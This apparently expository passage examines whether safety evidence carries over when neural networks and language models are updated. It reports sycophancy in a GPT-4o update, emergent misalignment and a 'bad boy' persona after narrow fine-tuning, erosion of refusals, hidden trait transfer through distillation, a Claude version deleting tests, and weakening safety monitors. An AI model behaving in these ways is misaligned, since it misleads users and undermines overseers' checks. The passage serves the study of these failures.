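Other research suggests that the effects weaken as inputs become less alike. *Stiffness* (2019) uses the term "stiffness" to mean the alignment between the loss gradients of two examples. When stiffness is positive, a small step that reduces the loss on one example also reduces it on the other. *Generalization vs. Memorization in Autoregressive Deep Learning* (2025) reports that the distance at which average stiffness first falls to zero shrinks during training. The 2025 paper also describes local elasticity, a property of some networks in which an update changes predictions only close to the training example.

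This is good evidence that not every update disturbs all outputs equally, but it does not establish which inputs an update will leave unaffected. An average effect of zero can include positive and negative effects on individual inputs that cancel out. Distance between inputs is also a poor guide to safety, since a photograph of an empty road at dusk may differ by only a few pixels from one with a faraway pedestrian.

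### Why different tasks use the same weights

Training changes any weight if doing so reduces the loss, and many tasks benefit from the same intermediate results. Detecting edges, for example, helps a network recognise both cyclists and pedestrians. Networks therefore tend to develop distributed representations, in which each feature of the input corresponds to a pattern across many units, and each unit is part of many patterns.

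Features can share units without interfering with each other. Suppose a layer has two units and represents one feature by the outputs (0.8, 0.6) and another by (−0.6, 0.8). Both units respond to both features, but the two patterns are orthogonal. If a developer trains a linear output on the first feature, both of the output's weights change, but its value for the second feature stays the same.

Interference is harder to avoid when a layer represents more features than it has dimensions, which researchers call superposition. A space with 1,000 dimensions contains at most 1,000 mutually orthogonal directions, so if a layer of that size represents more than 1,000 features, some must overlap.

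*Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) gives the example of representing three colours in two dimensions. If their directions are evenly spaced, they are 120 degrees apart, and the inner product of any two is −0.5. Suppose a developer takes one training step on red for a linear output, with an error of −1 and a learning rate of 0.1. The output rises by 0.1 for red and falls by 0.05 for both green and blue. With three dimensions, the directions could be orthogonal, and training on red would not change the output for green or blue.

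A network can tolerate this overlap if its features are sparse, meaning that each is absent from most inputs. If red is present and green is not, a rectified unit reading the green direction receives −0.5 and outputs zero. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes an extreme case in which two features share a single dimension. As the features become rarer, a rectified readout recovers both almost perfectly, while any linear readout misses at least half the variation in each.

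*Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) demonstrated the effect in small networks, but warned that it was "very unclear what to generalize to real networks". *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025) shows that, in the same kind of network, features overlap more as more of them share the available dimensions. Shi and colleagues point out that the features of a trained network are usually unknown, so researchers must estimate them. Superposition is therefore a plausible reason why tasks interfere in large models, but nobody can yet list the features and calculate how much of the interference it causes.

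### "Changing Anything Changes Everything"

Engineers had noticed the practical problem before this research on superposition. *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems* (Sculley, Holt and colleagues, 2015) draws on experience at Google to explain why machine-learning systems are expensive to maintain. One reason it gives is the CACE principle, short for "Changing Anything Changes Everything".

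The principle was originally about a model's inputs. If the distribution of one input changes, retraining may change how the model uses all the others. For example, a model might predict a room's temperature from two identical thermometers, each with a weight of 0.5. If the developer removes one thermometer and retrains the model, the weight on the other rises to 1. A fault in the remaining thermometer, which nobody altered, now causes twice the error it did before.

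Sculley and colleagues extended the principle to learning settings, data selection and almost every other adjustment a developer can make. They thought strict boundaries were hard to enforce because people use machine learning precisely when they cannot express the desired behaviour in ordinary code.

Their warning comes from practical experience, and their paper did not test whether everything really changes. The gradient formula supports a weaker claim, that a training step can change any output whose gradient overlaps with the training example's. Their suggested remedies also allow for unexpected changes. One is to monitor predictions separately for different groups of inputs. Another is to keep several models separate and combine their outputs, although improving one model can make the combination worse if its remaining errors coincide more often with those of the others.

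### How many weights does an update change?

Reinforcement learning seems to be an exception to the rule that training changes nearly every weight. In *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models*, Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2025) compared published models before and after this kind of training. They found that it left between 68.5 and 96 per cent of the weights effectively unchanged, including 86 per cent in DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a large reasoning model. Supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns from prepared examples, left only 6 to 15 per cent unchanged.

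The type of training data seems to matter more than the algorithm. When Mukherjee and colleagues used supervised fine-tuning to train a model on its own answers, about 90 per cent of the weights stayed the same.

In two cases, the researchers also repeated the training while freezing every weight that had not changed the first time. The resulting models were almost identical to those from the original training and did at least as well on the tests. So the frozen weights did not need to change, but the researchers could identify them only after completing the first training run.

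Part of the effect comes from rounding. Training software commonly keeps a precise copy of each weight and rounds it to the 16-bit BF16 format when the network runs. *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* (Miahi and Belilovsky, 2026) reports that about 99 per cent of weights had a nonzero gradient at each step, but about 99 per cent of the rounded weights did not change. The rounded weight changes only if the precise one moves by more than roughly 1/256 of its value. For a weight of 0.01 that is about 0.00004, while a typical step in the paper's experiments was about 0.000003. The precise copy keeps these small changes, so after about 13 steps in the same direction the rounded weight would change too.

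Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Path Not Taken*, argued that Mukherjee's fixed threshold for calling two weights equal was unreliable, because the gaps between BF16 numbers depend on their size. Using a threshold that accounts for this, they found that reinforcement learning left 36 to 92 per cent of weights unchanged, compared with 0.6 to 18.8 per cent for supervised fine-tuning. The contrast remains, but with a wider range. When they raised the learning rate, most of the apparent sparsity disappeared.

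They do not think rounding is the whole explanation, because separate training runs tend to change the same weights. They compared five models that developers had trained from the same starting point with different data and algorithms. In one block of layers, both runs in a pair changed about 58 per cent of the weights that either changed, compared with about 44 per cent expected by chance. Developers can therefore partly predict where the visible changes will be, which helps meet the first requirement of locality, that changes occur in a known place.

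### Why the count says little about behaviour

Changing one weight can affect every output. If a developer raises the number added to the "pedestrian" score in a classifier's last layer, that score rises for every image. Mukherjee and colleagues found that the altered weights were spread across nearly all of the model's grids, so the model uses some of them to process every input. In a grid with 4,096 columns, changing 14 per cent of the weights alters an average of about 570 of the weights used to compute each output number.

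Conversely, a developer can change many weights without changing any output. For example, doubling the weights that lead into a rectified unit and halving those that lead out of it doesn't change what the network computes. Zhu and colleagues similarly used rotations in their experiments to change the weights while preserving the network's function.

Between these extremes, the result depends on whether the changes reinforce each other. Suppose an update changes a billion weights, and each change moves some score by a billionth. If all the effects have the same sign, the score moves by 1. If the signs are random, it typically moves by about 0.00003. Training selects changes that reinforce each other on the training examples, and these changes also tend to reinforce each other on any other input with a similar gradient.

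The rank of a change, which is the number of independent directions it contains, is more informative than the number of weights changed. Adding 0.001 to every weight in a 4,096 by 4,096 grid changes every weight, but the change has a rank of only 1 and does not affect the output for any list of inputs that adds up to zero. Adding 0.001 only to the 4,096 weights on the diagonal changes 0.02 per cent of the grid, but the change has full rank and alters the output for every nonzero input.

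The updates that Mukherjee and colleagues measured were closer to the diagonal case. These updates changed few weights but had more than 99 per cent of the maximum rank, so they left almost no directions untouched within each grid.

A low-rank adapter of rank 8 can alter every weight in a layer's weight matrix, but it responds to only 8 independent directions in the 4,096 numbers entering that layer. If an input has no component in any of those directions, the adapter has no effect at that layer.

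A developer can check this constraint for a particular input, but inputs rarely avoid all eight directions exactly, and a model usually has adapters in many layers. If the inputs to a layer share a direction, as the features in Tomihari's experiments largely did, an adapter that responds to that direction can affect all of them. A low-rank adapter can also learn a lot. Zhu and colleagues cite a report that adapters of rank 1 can match the performance of full reinforcement learning. *Linearization Explains Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models* (2026) describes an earlier proof that the difference between gradient overlaps under low-rank adaptation and under full fine-tuning is bounded. Where that bound is small, an adapter should interfere with other tasks in much the same way as full fine-tuning.

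### What still corresponds after each kind of update

Gradient overlap helps predict the effects of an update only if the new version starts from the old one's weights and stays close to them. When a developer retrains a network from a new random start, the old gradients provide no information about the new weights, and units in the same position no longer correspond. The two versions may still share training data, code and requirements.

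Fine-tuning keeps every weight in its position, and some of the larger structure may survive too. Zhu and colleagues examined the main directions in which each grid of weights stretches its inputs. Reinforcement learning rotated these directions less than supervised fine-tuning did, so the old and new versions correspond more closely after reinforcement learning. But this finding is about the grids, and a small rotation could still change an answer that was close to a threshold.

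Merging combines the weights of two or more trained networks, often by averaging them, and the result depends heavily on whether the networks share an origin. For example, two small networks can both compute the absolute value of a number by adding max(0, x) and max(0, −x), but with the two units in opposite orders. The weights leading into the units are then 1 and −1 in one network and −1 and 1 in the other. Both networks are correct for every input, but averaging these weights gives 0 and 0, so the merged network always outputs zero.

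If both networks were fine-tuned from the same baseline, their units are more likely to match, but their changes can still interact. For example, suppose a network computes a·b·x, with a and b both equal to 1. One developer raises a to 2 and another raises b to 2, so each version outputs 2 when x is 1. A merge that adds both changes to the baseline outputs 4, whereas adding their separate effects would predict 3. Tests of the two versions wouldn't reveal this interaction, because neither contains both changes.

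A distilled student may have two predecessors. DeepSeek produced DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B by training a small existing model, Qwen-1.5B, to imitate its much larger R1. Each of the student's weights corresponds to the weight in the same position in Qwen-1.5B, although Zhu and colleagues found only 2.8 per cent of them unchanged. The student is connected to R1 through its behaviour, and a developer would probably want to reuse R1's safety evidence rather than Qwen-1.5B's.

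How much of that behaviour the student acquires also depends on gradient overlap. Suppose the teacher is a linear model with weights (1, 2), and the student starts with weights (0, 0) and trains only on the input (1, 0). The student ends with weights (1, 0) and matches the teacher on that input, but at (0, 1) the teacher outputs 2 and the student still outputs 0. The gradients at the two inputs don't overlap, so training on the first doesn't change the output at the second. In fine-tuning, this would have preserved an old test result at (0, 1), but in distillation it means the student has learned nothing about the teacher's behaviour there.

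## How much unintended change do model updates cause?

Gradient overlap explains how an update can cause unintended changes in behaviour, but not how often this happens. To measure this, researchers give the same questions to the old and new versions of a model. The results cannot settle whether old evidence still applies, but they matter for derivative certification because a regulator might reasonably accept a light retest if unintended changes were rare and minor.

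### New errors behind a better average

A negative flip is a case that the old model got right and the new model gets wrong. Suppose an update raises a classifier's accuracy on 10,000 test cases from 90 to 92 per cent, while 3 per cent of the cases flip from right to wrong.

| | New version right | New version wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old version right | 8,700 | 300 | 9,000 |
| Old version wrong | 500 | 500 | 1,000 |
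| Total | 9,200 | 800 | 10,000 |

The new version corrects 500 errors and makes 300 new ones, so more than a third of its 800 errors are new. You could not tell this from accuracy alone, since a rise from 90 to 92 per cent could involve anywhere from 0 to 800 negative flips. A developer who kept the 9,000 old passes as evidence would be wrong about 300 of them.

Yan, Xiong and colleagues (2020), in *Positive-Congruent Training*, introduced the negative flip rate, the share of all test cases that the old model gets right and the new one gets wrong. They found that negative flips can occur even when the data and design stay the same. When they trained the same image classifier twice on the same pictures, the error rates were 30.2 and 30.3 per cent, but 6.4 per cent of the test images were negative flips.

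They also tested whether starting from the old weights prevents negative flips, and found that it prevented few. In one update, the old model had learned from half the pictures in each class and the new one learned from all of them. Training from scratch produced 3.98 per cent negative flips, and fine-tuning the old model produced 3.28 per cent, with a slightly smaller gain in accuracy. When the update doubled the number of classes instead, the figures were 8.05 and 7.96 per cent.

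Language models behave similarly. In *MUSCLE*, Echterhoff, Faghri and colleagues (2024) trained adapters for the same task on a base model and its successor, using the same procedure. The last column below shows the share of the old model's successes that the update lost, calculated by dividing their flip rate by the old model's accuracy.

| Update | Test | Old accuracy (%) | New accuracy (%) | Negative flips (% of all cases) | Old successes lost (%) |
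|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 1 to Llama 2 | HellaSwag (language understanding) | 72.7 | 72.9 | 10.3 | 14 |
| Llama 1 to Llama 2 | PIQA (common sense) | 74.9 | 74.8 | 11.6 | 15 |
| Phi 1.5 to Phi 2 | HellaSwag | 69.8 | 78.0 | 3.1 | 4 |
| Llama 1 to Llama 2 | GSM8K (school mathematics) | 24.5 | 33.1 | 8.5 | 35 |

On HellaSwag, Llama's average score barely changed, but one answer in ten went from right to wrong. On GSM8K, the average rose by almost 9 points, but the new version failed about a third of the problems the old one had solved. These were small models by current standards, and the update replaced the whole base model, so the figures probably overstate the change a light fine-tune would cause.

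### Separating real changes from chance

Commercial language models usually choose their words partly at random, so an answer can flip even if the model has not changed. To account for this, Xu and Wu (2026), in *What Aggregate Scores Miss*, asked three OpenAI models, GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, the same 900 questions 50 times each. They counted a question as reliably worse if the share of correct answers fell by at least 20 percentage points and the fall was statistically significant. As a check, they reran the analysis with the version labels randomly shuffled, 1,000 times, and found essentially no reliable changes.

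From GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5, the average score rose on all three tests, by 2.3 points for specialist knowledge, 7.3 for hard mathematics and 1.9 for following instructions. Yet GPT-5.5 did reliably worse on 5.0, 6.0 and 8.3 per cent of the questions in those tests, respectively. The next update raised the average for knowledge but lowered the other two. In every comparison, the newer model did reliably better on some questions and reliably worse on others.

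Xu and Wu then simulated an evaluator who asks each question only once. Across all their comparisons, this produced 175 apparent negative flips, of which 87 were reliable regressions. In another 34, the new model was actually equivalent or better, and the rest were inconclusive. The single run also missed 115 of the 202 reliable regressions. A small retest after an update can therefore both raise false alarms and miss real regressions.

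The researchers' percentages do not apply to ordinary use, because they chose tests that the models passed only some of the time and rejected those that the models nearly always passed. They also compared products as sold, without establishing how much each model was derived from the previous one's weights.

### When the format changes

Some updates change how a model presents its answers but leave its ability intact. In Xu and Wu's comparison of GPT-5.5 with GPT-5.6 Sol, the instruction-following score fell by 3.9 points under strict marking, but by only 0.04 points when the marking software ignored small differences in format. A person reading the answers might not notice these differences, but they could break a program that expects an exact format.

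The size of the change can also depend on the prompt. *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments* (2026) examined models that judge whether a document answers a search query. Moving from Gemini 2.5 Flash to Gemini 3.5 produced regressions in 4.8 per cent of cases with one standard prompt and 11.5 per cent with another. Two developers who test the same update with different prompts could therefore reach different conclusions about its safety.

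A habit can even disappear in one version and return in a later one. *Co-Located Tests, Better AI Code* (2026) asked several versions of Anthropic's Claude to work on programs with small tests written into the code. Claude Haiku 3 kept all the Python tests, Haiku 3.5 deleted them all, and Haiku 4.5 kept them all. Checking only whether the code was correct would not have revealed this difference.

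*Test Before You Deploy* (2026) reports similar problems in a small manual trial of Claude models, including a version that wrote JavaScript when the task called for Python. In one case, a database function passed every test one day and failed a security test the next, with the same model. The paper suggests that the provider had silently changed its infrastructure. The difference could also be due to chance, since Xu and Wu found single answers to be unreliable.

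### Narrow training with broad effects

In the cases above, the new errors were on the kinds of task that developers routinely test. Emergent misalignment is more troubling for a safety case, because training on a narrow task changes a model's behavior in areas with no obvious connection to that task. Betley and colleagues first reported the effect in 2025 (journal version 2026). After they fine-tuned language models to write code with security flaws, the models gave harmful or malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming.

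Other researchers have since produced the effect with different data. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) fine-tuned the open-weight model Llama-3.3-70B on risky financial advice. The rate of misaligned answers rose from 0 to 40.7 per cent, and the model's score on an honesty test fell from 56.3 to 46.2 per cent. Reinforcement learning can have a similar effect. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), OpenAI researchers rewarded a version of the reasoning model o3-mini for insecure code or incorrect advice. In its written reasoning, the model sometimes took on a different persona, such as a "bad boy", instead of describing itself as ChatGPT.

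To attribute the effect to the harmful content, researchers need a control model given the same amount of similar but harmless training. Betley and colleagues trained one on the same vulnerable code, with requests that gave an educational reason for wanting it, and most of the effect disappeared. *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona* (2026) pairs harmful medical advice with a matched set of good advice. Some experiments lack a good control. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) compiled 49 data sets from this literature and ran experiments with 13 that induce the effect. Twelve had a control with the same prompts. The exception was the original insecure code, whose secure counterpart shared fewer than 5 per cent of its prompts.

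The replications are mixed. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) reports that Schreiber and Goldstein found the effect consistently across repeated training runs in only 2 of 12 open-weight models, mostly at the largest sizes. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) kept the content of the training data but changed the format of the prompts, for example so that they no longer asked for advice. This reduced the effect by an average of 52.5 per cent.

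*An Emergent Mirage* (2026) also induces misalignment through narrow fine-tuning but argues that it is much more brittle than earlier papers implied. At first, a handful of good examples seemed to erase it almost immediately. When the researchers standardised the data while preserving its meaning, they could again push the model back and forth between good and bad behaviour. They suspect that some reported effects come partly from superficial properties of the data, such as answer length.

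This contrary evidence makes emergent misalignment look less like a general law of fine-tuning, but it does not help a developer who wants to keep old evidence. If the effect depends on the model, the format of the data and perhaps the length of the answers, the developer cannot tell which behaviours an update will affect from the subject of the training data alone. A change impact analysis that classed medical questions as unaffected by training on code would have been wrong for some models but not others.

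*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* cites work by Dubiński and colleagues on three methods that developers use to remove misalignment. The methods reduced it, but what remained appeared only in response to particular triggers, including harmless prompts. A repaired model could therefore pass the test that exposed the original fault and still misbehave in other situations.

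### Harmless training data

Most developers do not train on insecure code or bad medical advice, but ordinary fine-tuning may also weaken safety behaviour such as refusing to help with a crime. In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (2023), Qi, Zeng and colleagues reported that Llama 2 and GPT-3.5 Turbo complied with more harmful requests after fine-tuning on widely used, harmless instruction data. The increase was smaller than after training on harmful data.

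One plausible reason is that such data sets consist almost entirely of helpful answers, with few if any examples that call for a refusal, so training on them makes the model more likely to comply. Nobody reading the data would find anything dangerous in it, because the problem is the lack of refusals.

The control models in the misalignment experiments support the same conclusion. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* reports that the controls sometimes show misalignment, and that researchers should treat it as a matter of degree. Harmless fine-tuning seems to do much less damage than harmful fine-tuning, but a developer cannot assume that it does none.

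### Traits passed on through distillation

When a developer distils a model, the training data may reveal even less about what the student will learn. Cloud and colleagues described subliminal learning in 2025. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) summarises their method, in which researchers prompt a teacher model to have a trait, such as an obsession with cats, and then ask it to do something unrelated, such as continue a sequence of numbers. The student trains only on the numbers, which never mention cats, but it sometimes names cats as its favourite animal when asked.

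Cloud and colleagues found the effect reliably in GPT-4o and the GPT-4.1 family, and also showed it in Qwen2.5-7B, a small open-weight model. They found that the teacher and student must share a starting model. The effect therefore depends on how the two models' weights are related, and a person who inspected only the teacher's numbers could not detect it.

A linear model with two weights shows why the starting point matters. Suppose the teacher and student both start at (1, 1), and training for the trait moves the teacher to (2, 1). On the input that reveals the trait, (1, 0), the teacher outputs 2 and the student outputs 1. The developer then trains the student to match the teacher on a different input, (1, 1), where the teacher outputs 3 and the student outputs 2. One step with a learning rate of 0.1 moves the student to (1.1, 1.1). Its output on the trait input rises from 1 to 1.1, closer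 to the teacher's 2.

Now suppose the student starts at (0, 4). On the training input it outputs 4, which is too high, so the same step lowers both weights by 0.1. Its output on the trait input falls from 0 to −0.1, which is further from the teacher's output of 2.

More generally, let d be the difference between the teacher's weights and the shared starting point, and g the gradient on the training input. The student's first step is approximately

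Δw = η (g·d) g

The inner product of this step with d is η(g·d)², which is never negative. So to a first approximation, training on any input either moves the student's weights towards the teacher's or leaves the distance between them in that direction unchanged. The student may still not acquire a particular trait, because its output on one input can move the wrong way. The movement may also be too small to notice.

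*Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* attributes subliminal learning to low-rank adapters, which would make it much less general than it first appeared. The paper focuses on open-weight models because OpenAI does not publish the details of its fine-tuning procedure, so the original GPT results remain harder to explain. Whether or not the effect depends on these adapters, a developer who has removed every mention of an unwanted trait from a teacher's output still has to test the student for it.

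### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

Laboratory experiments often use deliberately bad data or small models, but OpenAI's update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, was an ordinary commercial release. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update made the model noticeably more sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

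The update combined several changes, including better use of user feedback, the model's memory of earlier conversations and more recent data. One of them added a reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. Each change looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately, but the company's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. Transport Canada's concern about assessing aircraft changes one at a time applies here too.

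OpenAI did test the combined model before release:

| Test before release | What it covered | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Automated evaluations | Mathematics, coding, chat quality, personality and general usefulness | Results generally looked good |
| Safety evaluations | Mainly direct harm by malicious users, plus high-stakes topics such as suicide and health | None of the tests that could block a launch tracked sycophancy |
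| Expert testers | How the model felt in conversation | Some said its behaviour felt slightly off |
| Trial with a small number of users | Ratings, preferences and patterns of use | Users seemed to like the model |

OpenAI released the update despite the testers' doubts because the user trial was positive. It completed the rollout on 25 April, concluded by the 27th that the behaviour was unacceptable, and began restoring the previous version the next day. The company later wrote that the launch had been the wrong decision and that it would add tests for sycophancy to its release process.

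OpenAI had tested the new version, so the failure did not come from relying on old evidence. The tests failed because they did not cover the behaviour that changed, and the trial with users was misleading because people tend to like being agreed with. This is a serious problem for anyone who hopes to rely on retesting instead of locality. An engineer who knows where a change's effects end can concentrate on the area within that limit, but OpenAI had to guess which behaviours to test.

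A smaller case followed in 2026. Xu and Wu quote OpenAI's Thibault Sottiaux, who said in July that before launching GPT-5.6 Sol the team had looked at average and median usage and missed cases where usage was much higher. Xu and Wu's measurements show how this can happen. On the instruction-following test, the median number of tokens (fragments of text) per request rose 13 per cent from GPT-5.5 to Sol, while the level that only one request in twenty exceeded rose 68 per cent.

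### What survives an update

Updating a modern language model does not usually cause catastrophic forgetting, a severe loss of earlier skills during new training. Harmon (2025), in *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale*, counted how many answers changed from right to wrong, and from wrong to right, after different kinds of further training. When developers turned a base model into an assistant through supervised fine-tuning or reinforcement learning, forgetting was low to moderate, and gains in mathematics and logic were moderate to large. Training an existing assistant further on a small amount of data changed little in either direction. With more data, the effects were mixed.

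Much also stayed the same in Xu and Wu's comparisons, even though they had chosen tests on which change was likely. The old and new versions gave practically equivalent answers to between 54 and 80 per cent of the questions.

The training method affects how much of a model's other behavior changes. *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less* (Biderman et al., 2024) compared LoRA adapters with full fine-tuning on programming and mathematics. Models trained with adapters usually learned the new subject less well but kept more of their other abilities. A developer might still hesitate to rely on this for safety, because *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* attributes the transfer of hidden traits to adapters.

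Reinforcement learning appears to have a similar advantage. *RL's Razor* (Pari, Shenfeld and Agrawal, 2025) argues that a model forgets less under online reinforcement learning, where it trains on answers it has just produced, than under supervised fine-tuning. Online training can only reward answers the model already gives some of the time, so it tends to find a solution close to the model's existing behaviour. Supervised fine-tuning pulls the model towards answers someone else wrote, which may be much further from that behaviour. This fits the finding by Mukherjee and colleagues that training a model on its own answers leaves most of its weights unchanged.

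Developers can also train directly for consistency. Yan and colleagues penalised a new classifier for departing from the old one, especially on images that the old one had classified correctly. In the experiment where they trained the same design twice, this reduced negative flips from 6.4 to 2.4 per cent but slightly raised the error rate. Echterhoff and colleagues used a related method to cut the flips between Llama 1 and Llama 2 on HellaSwag from 10.3 to 6.1 per cent of cases, and accuracy also improved. Neither method eliminated the flips, and a developer can apply the penalty only to examples in the training set.

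### Predicting the size and kind of change

If developers could predict which behaviour an update will disturb, they could retest only that behaviour. The change in average performance is one clue. Echterhoff and colleagues found more negative flips when the old and new models had similar scores, so an update that barely changes the average score may need more retesting than one that improves it a lot.

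Another candidate is KL divergence, a measure of the difference between two models' outputs that developers also use in distillation. Sheng and Lu (2026) write in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* that *RL's Razor* found it reliably predicts how much a model forgets, while a study by Chen, Razin and colleagues found it limited and inconsistent. Both earlier studies looked at total forgetting in controlled experiments, which isn't enough for a tester to choose between individual cases.

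Sheng and Lu tried to predict individual negative flips in real updates to open-weight models such as Qwen, Llama and Gemma. They scored each signal by how often it ranked a true flip above a case that didn't flip, so guessing would score 0.5. The old model's low confidence scored 0.74 to 0.84 on a multiple-choice test in five updates within the same model family. On a programming test it scored 0.44 to 0.64, which is little better than guessing. Measures that compared the two versions improved prediction more for programming and harder mathematics, but no signal was best for every task or every update.

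They also simulated a system that sends the riskiest 10 per cent of requests to the old model. This repaired some negative flips but also lost some of the new model's improvements. Only one of the three examples they highlight produced a clear net gain, of 1.8 percentage points.

Even a perfect measure of the size of a change would not show what kind of change it was. Suppose a model answers a borderline request helpfully 90 per cent of the time, refuses 5 per cent and gives dangerous advice 5 per cent. One update reduces helpful answers to 85 per cent and increases refusals to 10 per cent. Another reduces helpful answers by the same amount but increases dangerous advice to 10 per cent. The KL divergence from the old version is about 0.017 in both cases, although the first update made the model more cautious and the second doubled its rate of dangerous advice.

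Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, come closer to predicting the kind of unintended change. Before any narrow fine-tuning, they recorded the numbers inside a model as it read each evaluation question. They found that they could use these numbers to predict how misaligned the model's answers to the different questions would be after fine-tuning. A developer could use such predictions to decide which questions to retest first. But the researchers already knew to look for misalignment and had questions designed to reveal it. OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy in April 2025, so even an accurate forecast of all its test results would not have revealed the sycophancy in its GPT-4o update.

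## Can a modular design confine an update?

OpenAI's experience with GPT-4o suggests that developers cannot reliably predict which behaviours an update will change. They might instead build a system that limits which behaviours an update can change. Parnas's modules do this for conventional programs, and researchers have tried several ways to do something similar with neural networks. The coarsest is to treat the whole network as one replaceable module in a larger system.

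### The whole network as one component

Salay, Czarnecki and colleagues (2021), in *The missing link*, propose a template for the part of a self-driving car's safety case that connects the risk of a crash to the performance of a perception component, such as an object detector. They separate the task, such as finding the vehicles around the car, from the component that performs it. The structure of the argument depends only on the task, while some of the numbers in it come from the component.

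Their case study is a car approaching a stopped vehicle. A neural network checks laser-scanner data for vehicles ten times a second and passes the results to tracking software, which drops a vehicle only after the network has missed it in nine consecutive frames. The researchers calculated from physics and simulation that, even in the worst case, braking would then have to stop for about five more frames to cause a crash. A crash therefore requires the network to miss the vehicle in at least 14 frames of the approach, which lasts at most 55 frames.

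In tests, the network missed the vehicle ahead in 5.2 per cent of frames from ordinary scenes and 4.5 per cent from crowded ones. After allowing for sampling error and assuming that misses are independent, the researchers put the chance of 14 or more misses in an approach at no more than about 1 in 10,000.

A developer who retrains the network has to measure the miss rates again, but can reuse the test frames and recalculate the rest automatically. The braking calculations, the tracker's nine-frame rule and the estimate of how often the car meets a stopped vehicle stay the same. Salay and colleagues conclude that the effect of changing the component is well localised.

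This conclusion depends on assumptions that retraining could invalidate. Suppose two networks each miss the vehicle ahead in 5 per cent of frames. One misses frames at random, so its chance of missing 14 or more out of 55 is about 4 in 10 million. The other detects 19 vehicles out of 20 in every frame but never detects the twentieth, so its chance of missing that many is 1 in 20. The researchers acknowledge that misses are probably not independent for unusual-looking cars. A developer who retrains the network should therefore check the pattern of misses as well as the rate.

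### A monitor that becomes less effective

The template also assumes that the car's other components work as designed. Terrosi, Strigini and Bondavalli (2022), in *Impact of Machine Learning on Safety Monitors*, tested the related assumption that an unchanged safety monitor remains as effective when the network it monitors improves.

They trained a network to drive a simulated car and saved five versions along the way. A separate monitor, which used conventional software and its own laser scanner, applied the brakes if it detected an imminent collision. The researchers ran each version through 2,400 scenarios without the monitor. They then replayed each run with the monitor able to brake in the last two seconds before the crash. These are the results for two of the versions with twice the normal number of vehicles on the road:

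| | Crashes per km without the monitor | Share of crashes the monitor prevented | Crashes per km with the monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Version 2 | 0.69 | 75% | 0.17 |
| Version 5 | 0.51 | 60% | 0.20 |
| Version 5, if the monitor had remained as effective | 0.51 | 75% | 0.13 |

Further training made the network alone safer but the car as a whole less safe. Over 100 kilometres, version 2 would have caused 69 crashes, and the monitor could prevent about 52 of them. Version 5 would have caused 51, and the monitor could prevent about 31. Training had removed about 21 crashes that the monitor would have prevented and added about three that it could not prevent. An engineer who reused the monitor's old success rate would have underestimated version 5's crash rate by 39 per cent, averaged over all four traffic conditions.

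Terrosi and colleagues present this only as proof that the effect can occur. Their car was at an early stage of training and crashed far more often than any real product would. With the monitor on, version 5 was safer than version 1 in all four traffic conditions, so most of the training helped. But they conclude that engineers must assess the network and the monitor together after every change, so a separate monitor saves much less work than it seemed to.

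The two studies are compatible. The tracker drops a vehicle after nine missed frames whichever network it is connected to, so that finding still holds after the network is retrained. The monitor's 75 per cent success rate is an average over the dangerous situations that version 2 created, so it depends on the network as well as the monitor, much as the harm from a faulty angle sensor on the 737 MAX depended on MCAS.

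### When the network is nearly the whole product

A boundary around the network saves less work when the network is a general-purpose model than when it is the detector in a self-driving car. Much of the car's safety evidence concerns things outside the detector, such as the brakes and surrounding traffic. Engineers can also list most of the car's hazards in advance. Salay and colleagues mention a US catalogue of pre-crash scenarios that covers 99.4 per cent of reported light-vehicle crashes.

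The developer of a chatbot has no comparable catalogue and cannot define a single task with a correct output for every input. Most of the safety evidence comes from the network itself. A filter that screens the chatbot's answers would create the same difficulty as the car's monitor. One that blocks 95 per cent of the old model's dangerous answers may block a smaller share of the new model's, because retraining can change how those answers are worded.

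To keep more of the evidence, the developer would need boundaries inside the network.

### Retraining only some of the layers

The York group's proposal, which Picardi and colleagues call transfer assurance, is to freeze part of a network and reassess only what the retraining affects. It has three stages:

1. The developer builds the component and its safety case, then uses the assumptions in the case to decide what to monitor in service. For a speech recogniser trained on adult voices, a monitor might check for children's voices.
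2. When a monitor raises an alarm, or the developer wants an improvement, people assess how the change affects the safety case. They may decide to restrict how the system is used instead of retraining it.
3. If they do retrain, they update only some layers and repeat only the relevant parts of AMLAS, the group's assurance method.

The developer plans the retraining and the assurance together, so they could freeze a layer partly to preserve evidence. In the group's example, a developer who adds a new subclass of object must justify the new data and labels, but may not have to repeat the assurance work on the historic data or the frozen parts of the network.

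The developer can reasonably keep the evidence about historic data, because retraining does not make a correct label wrong. Evidence about the frozen layers is harder to keep, because the old tests measured the output of the whole network, including the layers that have changed. Evidence of some weaknesses still applies, since if the frozen layers turn two different images into the same numbers, the retrained layers cannot tell those images apart either. Evidence that the network classified an image correctly does not carry over, because that result also depended on the layers that have changed.

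The paper presents a concept and reports no experiments, so it does not show how much assurance work a developer could save or whether the result would be safe.

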